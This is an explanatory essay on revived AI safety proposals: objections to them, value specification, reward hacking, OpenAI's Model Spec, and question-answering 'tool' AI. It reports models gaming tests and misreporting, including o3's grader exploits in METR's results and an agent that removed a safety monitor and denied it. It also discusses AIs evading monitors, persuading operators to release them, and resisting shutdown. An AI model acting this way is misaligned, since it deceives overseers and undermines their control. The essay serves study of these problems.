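# Answered objections and changed questions in revived AI safety proposals

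## When an objection is answered and when its question has changed

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users want. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed many designs for making very capable AI safe. Some would restrict the AI to answering questions, have it imitate people, or let it look only one step ahead. Others would make it optimize mildly, make it accept shutdown, or have two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Two broader plans are to specify human values precisely enough for a machine to follow, and to fix AI step by step with the help of earlier AI.

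Critics had rejected several of these ideas by about 2020. The ideas came back, sometimes under new names, after the arrival of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. This revival does not show that the critics were wrong. A rejected idea may return because someone has found a flaw in the argument against it, or because engineers have started building a different kind of machine that the argument did not address. In the second case, the argument could still be sound.

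### Premises and outcomes

An objection to a safety design is an argument, and it helps to write out the premises. A typical older objection runs roughly like this:

1. The AI takes whichever available action scores highest under its goal.
2. The goal leaves out something that people care about.
3. When a goal leaves something out, the action that scores highest under it destroys that thing.

The objection's conclusion is that the AI destroys something people care about. If somebody shows that premise 3 is false even for the AI the critic had in mind, the objection has been answered. An objection is answered when someone shows that one of its premises was always false or that one of its steps does not follow.

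Suppose instead that premise 1 holds for the AI in the argument but not for the systems companies now build, which might, for instance, only predict text. Nobody has refuted the objection, and it may still be valid, but it concerns a different kind of system, so the question has changed.

A returning objection does not apply to weaker systems but applies again once they become more capable or developers train them differently. For example, if a company trains its text predictor hard to raise a score, premise 1 may become true after all.

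People can forget an objection once it has been answered, but if the question has changed instead, the matter stays settled only as long as developers keep building the same kind of system. An objection that returns is the most awkward case, because it comes after a run of good results.

### The perceptron

Neural networks went through a similar rejection and revival. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights. Around 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built networks he called perceptrons, which had a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines cannot do. Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the dispute in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*,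 using publications and interviews with participants.

The simplest of the limits concerns "exclusive or", where a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, and let the unit fire when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. It must not fire for (0,0), so θ ≥ 0. It must fire for (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires for (1,1), whatever the weights. Adding one unit between input and output solves the problem. The extra unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to an output unit that has a threshold of 0.5 and weights of 1 from the inputs. For (1,1) the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire, and its output is also correct in the other three cases.

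Minsky and Papert proved much more general results for single-layer networks. To tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even, at least one unit must be connected to every point. A machine that only adds up local evidence also cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece, and the proof resembles the one for exclusive or. Some long figures in two pieces become connected if either end is altered, but separate again if both are. Because no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the machine's total add together. Each change alone must raise the total, so both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the two pieces as one.

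The book offered little on networks with more layers beyond an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Researchers already knew that extra layers could compute exclusive or, but they lacked a good way to train them. Many readers still took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless, as Olazaran shows. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary handhold for the finished structure, and the engineer Bernard Widrow likewise thought that they had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove it useless. Both were right in effect that the theorems concerned the wrong machine, but they had no trained multilayer network to point to, and they persuaded few people.

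The missing method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented backpropagation. It calculates how much each weight in every layer contributes to the error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It requires units whose output varies smoothly, whereas older units jumped from off to on. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Olazaran that this looked like a very small change of assumption but was mathematically "like night to day". The first results were modest. A network needed 2,232 training presentations to learn exclusive or, and 45,200 to learn to tell whether an odd or even number of four inputs were on.

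Rumelhart and his colleagues said they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. They had answered the judgement about sterility, which turned out to be false, but not the theorems, for which the question had changed. Minsky later insisted in a LessWrong comment that backpropagation left none of the theorems "changed or 'refuted'", and Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that the book had really demonstrated "something much less than" the death of neural networks.

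Minsky and Papert also forecast in 1988 that methods like backpropagation would deteriorate on larger problems. A four-input network was too small to test this. Developers now train networks with a trillion weights by the same basic method, and performance has improved with size, so the forecast failed as a general one. A narrower claim has held up better. Minsky suspected, without proof, that a multilayer network without loops cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece unless the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of points in the image. He overestimated the growth needed. If successive layers keep doubling the length of path that the network can follow, the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of points. But a network of fixed depth and reasonable size might still succeed on small images and fail on large ones, in which case the objection would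 return as the images grew.

### Three assumptions about the machine

Many older objections to AI safety proposals rely on at least one of three assumptions. Two of them are easiest to state with a formula. A utility function U is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can choose the action with the highest expected number:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a stands for an action, o for an outcome, and P(o | a) for the probability of the outcome given the action.

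An unbounded optimizer is an idealized agent that searches all available actions and takes the one that scores highest, however extreme. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced the purest version, AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for proving theorems. Those theorems apply to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles AIXI.

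The assumption behind a hand-coded utility function is that programmers write U down. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined an unstoppable genie that asks for moral principles and then enforces them to the letter throughout the universe. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasurable moment. The genie causes disaster because it is both enormously powerful and literal. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day and specified a future architecture with a utility function over states of the world, which makes the assumption unusually explicit.

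Some people in that debate considered more than hand-coding. Muehlhauser had also written, with Anna Salamon, that learning good goals from reward and punishment "may be no easier". In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called this "overly pessimistic". The fact that nobody writes utility functions by hand any more therefore doesn't make every objection from the period obsolete.

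Sudden takeoff is a jump from weak to overwhelming capability that happens too fast for people to test, learn and correct. It matters because it makes every design error final. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains an early statement of the idea. It collects a 2008 online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold over some five million years, with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the main jump to come when an AI became good enough at AI research to redesign itself. Hanson doubted that any single system would get so far ahead of the others.

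Some critics held that their conclusions did not depend on how engineers build the machine. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, since a robot that is off wins no games, and that this was true whether it ran on neural nets or theorem provers. He reasoned that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. A system able to modify itself would notice such faults and remove them, until it behaved like an agent with a single explicit utility function. If Omohundro is right, a system that does not start out as an optimizer becomes one as it gets more capable, and many objections that seem to have given way to a different question will eventually apply again. However, his argument assumes that the system already pursues goals well enough to treat its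 inconsistencies as faults. Whether a given training method produces such a system is an empirical question.

### How developers make present systems

Developers build a current AI system in stages, and the stages differ in what they reward.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network on a vast body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which is small when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The text is fixed in advance and the network's outputs can't change it, so training never favours a prediction for its effects on the world. The result is a pretrained predictor, or base model, which can continue many kinds of text with no evident preference about what happens in it.

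Developers usually then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining, then this supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (RL). The first two steps use next-token prediction on outside data. In RL, the model learns from its own outputs. It produces an answer y, something assigns the answer a score R(y), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, which raises the average of R(y) over the model's outputs. This objective is much closer to the old formula for a*, though training only pushes the model towards higher scores and does not search all possible actions.

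In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters. The method turned base models into assistants such as ChatGPT without anyone having to write down what a good answer is. Its weakness is that the score tracks what looks good to people. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw seemed to be holding the ball. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

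More recently, developers have applied RL to tasks whose results a machine can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The score doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but the model can still exploit a faulty test. Developers and customers then deploy the model as an agent. A surrounding program gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Training on such tasks rewards whole sequences of actions based on their outcome.

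### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Much of the optimism about the old proposals dates from 2022 and 2023, when models were mostly predictors. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has described the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained on text "with a tiny bit of other training on top". Toby Ord quotes this remark in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) and argues that the emphasis in training has since moved to large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL).

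The move to RL was gradual. As late as June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later reported that OpenAI had used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from RL and other training after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, including coding. In February 2026, Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on RL.

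Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, says that 85% of the computation behind its 2026 model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an open base model. That figure lumps RL together with other training, which for the previous version included more next-token prediction on code. Even so, and although Composer 2.5 is a specialized coding model, the figure shows how far a product can now be from its base model.

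A larger share of computation does not mean a proportionally larger share of what the model learns. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text carries about 3 bits of new information for most of training, while an RL task that ends in success or failure yields at most one bit, often after the model has generated more than 10,000 tokens. Most of a model's knowledge about the world and about people therefore probably still comes from pretraining, which gives some support to the optimists of 2022. But the bit from RL concerns whether the model reached the result, and a modest number of such bits might considerably change how the model uses its knowledge. Ord grants that the value of information depends on what it is about.

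Ngo and colleagues give the most direct account of how the old worries could return by this route. They start from the complaint that earlier arguments used the concepts of classical AI, and ask which of those arguments still apply to neural networks that developers pretrain and then adjust with RL. They hypothesize that RL on long and varied tasks favours networks that represent possible outcomes internally, predict which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently choose plans that lead to favoured ones. Such a network contains an inner optimizer, a goal-directed process that may pursue something other than the training objective. Some of the conclusions that critics once drew about AIXI-like agents might hold for this network, even though no programmer wrote its goal and it is far from unbounded. Ngo and colleagues cite early evidence for their hypothesis, and leave open whether pretraining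 alone could produce such a network. Researchers also dispute whether we can learn much about far more capable systems from present ones.

### Four questions for each case

Sorting a revived proposal into one of the three outcomes takes four questions.

1. What did its supporters propose? Revived ideas often keep the old name and drop a demanding part, and an objection to the original may simply miss the later version.
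2. Which premises did the objection need? Critics often left them unstated, and an objection that mentions an unbounded optimizer may work just as well without one.
3. What changed? Somebody may have found an error in the argument, or developers may have started building something else. The perceptron case had both, for different parts of the same book.
4. What result would bring the objection back? An answer is worth most when someone gives it before the result is in. Yudkowsky did so for sudden takeoff in 2008, when he listed developments that "shouldn't happen" on his analysis. One was an AI that its programmers push up to human level and then beyond it, and that keeps improving smoothly from there without an explosion.

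## Specifying human values: from hand-coded utility functions to language models

The most obvious way to get an AI to do what people want is to tell it. Users of language models do this every day in ordinary sentences that leave most things unsaid, and developers now publish long plain-English documents about how their models should behave. One of the best-known arguments in AI safety was that no such list of wishes could be safe. It came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

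### The burning building

In 2007 Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that can reset time whenever the wrong thing happens. The user gives each outcome o a reset probability r(o), and the device shifts the odds accordingly:

P′(o) ∝ P(o) · (1 − r(o))

If the pump has a 99% chance of triggering a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. The pump has no mind and does not take instructions in English.

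Suppose a user in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The user holds up a photograph so that the pump can recognize her, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, far enough from the centre that a reset is unlikely. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, but a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

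If the user had ruled out explosions, the mother would fall from a window and break her neck instead. Each patch excludes only one foreseen disaster, so a complete list would have to record the user's verdict on every possible course of events. The user wants the mother alive and unburned, and preferably not terrified by her rescuer. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. These verdicts have a finite description because a brain is finite, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it was short. He concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all of the user's criteria would be safe, and it would hardly need to hear the wish.

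MIRI later applied the point to AI. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then head of the institute, used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. If a program scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, one more bucket always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so a machine that maximizes the expected score keeps adding water. MIRI's research agenda of the same year described a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Rather than propose a longer list of requirements, the agenda suggested that a system might learn human intentions in much the way that one can learn to recognize cats from examples, even though nobody can write down a rule for recognizing them.

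The objection to written wishes has four premises:

1. What a person wants from even a simple task depends on a great many separate values.
2. Whoever writes the instruction leaves some of them out.
3. The machine goes by what the instruction contains and has no other source for the rest.
4. A strong optimizer finds outcomes that do well on the written part and badly on the rest.

A 2012 restatement, *value is complex and fragile*, contains the plainest version of premise 3. A mind that did not evolve alongside ours "won't share our common sense", so a cake recipe for it would have to exclude squid, gamma radiation, Toyotas and an endless list of other things.

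Premise 4 requires more than a literal-minded machine. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a firefighter carries the mother 30 metres away, and one in a million that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Yudkowsky also describes using the pump on a machine that dispenses money, where the weight 1 − r(o) grows in proportion to the amount. If the weight grew in proportion to distance, the ordinary rescue would still be 30,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes likelier only if the weight rises more than 100,000-fold between 30 and 100 metres. The disaster therefore needs both an omission and a weight that rises very steeply with distance, so designers who cannot remove every omission can still try to limit how steeply the weight rises.

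### Barnett's argument

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's staff should now consider alignment easier than they had before. People often misreport his argument. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he opened his essay by asking readers not to interpret him that way. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

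Barnett's claim was about what MIRI had called value identification or value specification, which lies between understanding human values and being motivated by them. Solving this problem requires a function that people can use to judge a described outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI's understanding of human values is not enough, because the AI might lie about them or stay silent. Even an AI that provides the function might not be motivated by it. Barnett argued that MIRI had considered both specification and motivation hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving specification. It could tell people which outcomes were good about as well as an average human, at least in text, and it usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Programmers had not known how to write a "human value function", but he expected later models that also handled images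 to serve as an adequate one.

Barnett relied on MIRI's own texts for the historical half of the claim. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy, and in a 2017 talk he treated finding the right objective and making the system pursue it as separate tasks. Barnett also anticipated the objection that average human judgement is too low a standard. He answered that Yudkowsky's essay was about judgements its reader would make, and that nearly any adult knows not to blow up a building to empty it.

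### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger all rejected the argument. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting something as simple as which answers a person will approve. The difficulty, he said, was getting values into the AI's preferences rather than its predictions. In this view, complexity matters because it means more has to go into the preferences by a method that is already unreliable. In a May 2024 note added to the wishes essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay concerned what a superintelligence would need to want, and that its central example is not an AI.

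Bensinger argued that making an AI more capable should lead it to understand human values but not to care about them. Reality, as he put it, "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and probably at other things too, so training that makes it more capable will also correct the error. Bad goals need not cause any failures, so the same training need not correct them.

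A critic in the same discussion answered that developers decide what training corrects. They can fill half the training set with examples of good conduct and penalize a model for bad behaviour just as they do for false statements. Bensinger replied that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well throughout training because it had worked out that good behaviour served that goal, leaving no error to correct. The critic seems right that training can penalize conduct people recognize as bad, but Bensinger also seems right that a system's conduct is limited evidence of its goals. Neither argument establishes how often training produces the kind of system Bensinger described.

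Soares instead objected that everyday moral questions do not test the hard cases. If Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, any competent model will answer that someone should call an ambulance. Soares recalled telling staff of an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for models than other questions. He had used "specification" to mean the more demanding task of picking out concepts that remain good when a superintelligence pursues them with all its power. His proposed test was to train a model only on text from before 1991, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it independently produces ideas like having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass, and said that a model that did would still not have solved the problem.

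The prediction about ethical questions is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. GPT-3 had come out in 2020, and another participant observed that Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it matched humans at science in general. The order matters in practice because, if machines had learned to understand English only on the brink of superintelligence, nobody could have used that understanding to help build them.

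The two sides also disagreed about the cauldron example. Bensinger said it illustrated a gap in theory, which was that nobody could formally describe an agent that fills a bucket, does no harm and stops. He said it was never a forecast about what deep learning could do. A critic replied that MIRI had repeatedly said nobody knew how to make a general AI carry out mundane tasks safely, and that GPT-4 was roughly such an AI and carried them out. The old texts support both readings, since they usually specified a powerful optimizer but also presented the choice of objective as a serious problem in itself.

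### Two meanings of "human values"

Part of the disagreement came from different uses of the term "human values". One participant noticed that Barnett and most of the commenters used it to mean what people say they want when asked, or say they would do in a given situation. MIRI's researchers tended to mean what people would want after ideal reflection, if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky had called coherent extrapolated volition.

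GPT-4 could report values in the everyday sense. Finding out people's values in the reflective sense requires new moral thinking about situations nobody has faced. That participant judged this about as difficult as original scientific work, and well beyond GPT-4.

The wishes essay contains both meanings. Its user wants the mother alive and unhurt, as any neighbour could have said. But its safe genie can be told to do what the user *should* wish for, which requires more than a neighbour's opinion. Barnett's best reply was that MIRI itself had advised developers to begin with AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had thought it very hard to communicate even that. Values in the everyday sense provide most of what such tasks require. They would not be enough for a machine that acted on a vast scale with no further correction, and GPT-4's good answers are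 little evidence of whether that machine is possible.

### The premise that fell

Language models removed premise 3. The Outcome Pump could only use a number for distance. A language model has learned what people take for granted from an enormous amount of text, and a short instruction can draw on that knowledge.

Yudkowsky stated his point in terms of description length, which also captures what language models change. K(V) is the length of the shortest full description of a person's values V, and K(V | M) is the length of the shortest description that is enough for a reader who already has the model M. Nothing since 2007 suggests that K(V) is small. But when M is a good language model, K(V | M) may be no more than the length of a sentence such as "do what a decent person would mean by this", because M already contains most of the morality.

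This is mainly a changed question. The essay is still right about the Outcome Pump, and a programmer who gives a strong optimizer a short formula can still expect unexpected and unwelcome results, but developers have mostly stopped building systems that way. One part of the old position has been answered. MIRI's writers expected that a usable specification of human values, at the level of an ordinary person, would take its own research effort, but it was a by-product of predicting text and fine-tuning on good answers. The forecast people attached to the narrow result failed even though the result itself held, as happened with the perceptron.

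The objection about caring holds up better because it never used premise 3. Given M, many other goals also have short descriptions, including "whatever the raters approve of" and "whatever makes the tests pass". On most training examples these goals favour the same behaviour as "what the user meant", so they get the same score, and the score cannot select the right one. Developers no longer have to specify a long and intricate morality, but training still has to settle on the right short pointer among several that look alike. In the 2023 discussion, one of Barnett's opponents compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also a short program but does not solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model's understanding can be part of the system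 that makes the decision. That is true, but it leaves open whether that understanding controls the decision.

### When a model's verdict and its actions differ

Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Nobody had a method for reading a model's motives directly, but one can look for cases where a model takes an action and then condemns it when asked.

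The evaluation group METR found such cases while testing models on programming and AI research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure elapsed time, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out true.

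After o3 produced the first of these plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The older textbook cases of reward hacking were different. An AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no idea what a race was, so it could not have known it was cheating.

METR also tried adding a sentence to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. The humans did, however, have easier ways to cheat, such as starting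 the clock late.

These results give limited support to the claim that a model can know what the user intends and not care. How often o3 cheated depended heavily on opportunity. METR caught an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. On a set of research tasks where the model could usually read the entire scoring function, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30%, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated every time. On some tasks o3 consistently judged its exploit to be what the user wanted, which looks more like a mistake about intentions than indifference to them. METR added that the model may have treated the tasks as a game, and that the scientific scenario was contrived enough that o3 could tell it was not real.

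The most likely explanation is that exploits score well, so reinforcement learning strengthens them. METR thought its test tasks probably resembled the settings where developers train models for high scores more than those where they train models to follow users' wishes. If so, METR left open the possibility that more training to follow users' wishes, in more varied settings, might be enough to remove the problem. It was more worried about the obvious remedy of penalizing a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, since that also rewards cheating the monitor misses.

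Later work suggests that greater capability alone will not fix this. According to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, in which a high score is a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST did not try to establish whether the models understood that they were breaking the spirit of a task, so this evidence does not show that they cheated knowingly. Other experiments have found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason makes them exploit flawed specifications substantially more often.

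One commenter who shared MIRI's outlook granted in 2023 that existing models did care about people's preferences. The commenter thought the important question was whether powerful models would care robustly, meaning with no competing goals, in new situations and under much stronger optimization. That is a better question than whether a model cares at all. o3 did not care robustly, at least on tasks where it could see how to get a high score without doing the work.

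### A specification in plain English

The closest thing in current use to a written specification of values is a document that models learn from. OpenAI's Model Spec describes in ordinary prose how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior", though the Spec contains nothing like a utility function. OpenAI published the first version of the Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on October 29, 2026.

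OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the latest revision because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new text is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attention to anyone the action affects.

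The Spec also ranks instructions, because the people giving them may disagree. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison with the previous version, describes five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root principle. OpenAI sets System rules to suit the product or the user's age, and developers can change Developer rules. Users can lift User rules by saying so, and Guidelines stop applying when the context makes clear that they should. OpenAI wants to keep as much as possible at the Guideline level to leave users free.

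Yudkowsky's wish-writers dealt with omissions by adding clauses, whereas OpenAI deleted most of the detailed rules on style and deliberately left many details to users' preferences. It also stated that the five values do not limit the human values a model should respect. This approach makes sense only if the system reading the text can fill in what is missing, so it would not have worked for the Outcome Pump.

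On the two meanings of "human values", the Spec has the model act on what people say they want and use its guess about their more considered wishes only to raise a question. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user is likely to regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would decide after reflection as the user's actual decision. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and flatly refusing both count as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little.

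Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found the new version much like the old one. He criticized its examples because many have answers that several principles support at once, so they teach little about cases where principles conflict. Soares, who was thinking of superintelligence, had made a similar complaint about everyday moral questions. Mowshowitz was concerned with conflicts that a model could face today.

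Some provisions are safeguards in case the rest of the document fails. The model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that go well beyond what a request implies, which is roughly the rule needed in the burning building example. OpenAI moved this principle from Root to User in October, so users can now waive it, a change that Mowshowitz regretted. A new Root principle requires the model to cooperate with monitoring, correction and shutdown by authorized people even when it is confident that they are wrong. Another passage requires it to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

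None of this guarantees behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, one of several such incidents in 2026. A clearer sentence in the Spec seems unlikely to have prevented this, given that METR had already tried adding clear sentences.

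### What would bring the objection back

The objection about caring and the objection about omissions would each be revived by a different result, and one experiment could look for both results. Researchers would take successive models from one developer, each more capable and trained with more reinforcement learning than the last. They would give the models the same long tasks, with flaws in the scoring that a model can find. They would then ask a separate copy of each model, which has no stake in the score, whether the model's actions were what the user wanted.

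If the copy's answer is no, and the share of such actions rises from one model to the next despite training against them, the objection about caring grows stronger. A falling share would be reassuring only if investigators had also looked for cheating that the developer's monitors could not detect, since training may just have taught the models to avoid the monitors.

The original objection from the burning building would apply again if the model's copy of human values rated an outcome highly but people who studied the outcome closely rejected it. The optimization would then have found a gap in the copy. To look for such gaps, researchers could examine plans picked by a very long search for whatever a language model rates most highly, in situations that human writing hardly covers. If the model's ratings kept rising as the search got longer while the approval of careful people began to fall,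 Premise 3 would be true again, because the optimizer would be working from an incomplete description of human values with no other source for the missing part.

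## AI that only answers questions: from Tool AI and Oracle AI to Scientist AI

If nobody can be sure that an AI has learned the right goals, one response is to take away its power to act. The AI would answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Chatbots have made this arrangement familiar, but the idea and most of the objections to it are older.

### Oracles and tools

An Oracle AI does nothing except answer questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system, including physical isolation and restrictions on its motives. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Much of the danger comes from an oracle that has aims of its own. A very capable system could pursue them through its answers, for example by talking its operators into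 letting it out of isolation.

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* had argued in 2008 that an oracle could not avoid having aims, because an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan what to learn, pick good answers out of an enormous number of possible ones, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to be useful. Yudkowsky thought optimization this powerful was dangerous even if its only purpose was to answer questions. One of his examples was an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick to answer.

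Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this debate had overlooked ordinary software. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument from a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Google Maps is much better than people at planning routes. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings. Deceiving the user would serve no purpose in this process. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and proposed that a generally intelligent AI could work the same way.

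In an exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote the design out as a few lines of pseudocode. In words, the program does the following:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with its predicted effects, in a form the user can explore.

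An agent would follow the same first three steps and then carry out the action. Karnofsky's tool therefore computes the old formula for a* in full, and its safety depends entirely on step 4, a plain instruction to summarize. No score depends on what the user believes or does afterwards, so nothing in the program favors deception.

### Four parts that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a design can sound safe in English and stop sounding safe once someone writes down the mathematics. He listed four parts that Karnofsky had assumed without explaining how they would work: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner, and a way to explain the plan to the user.

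Language models now supply the understanding of what users want, at least for everyday requests, as the debate over Barnett's argument showed. They also supply much of the world model. Karnofsky had imagined a prediction function of human quality running on better hardware, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could simply read such a function out of the brain. Training on text produced a usable one without that step. But a base model is trained to predict what someone would write, which is often different from what is true.

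The planner is harder to build because it can't check every possible action, just as Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky compared the task to Rubik's Cube, where it is easy to count the moves in a given solution but very difficult to find the shortest one. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that beats humanity at such problems must do original research and write its own programs. The plans it finds will depend on which ones its search can easily reach, as well as on the scoring rule. Current models write and run programs and do some original research, but developers obtained much of this ability through reinforcement learning on long tasks, the kind of training most likely to produce the goals that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

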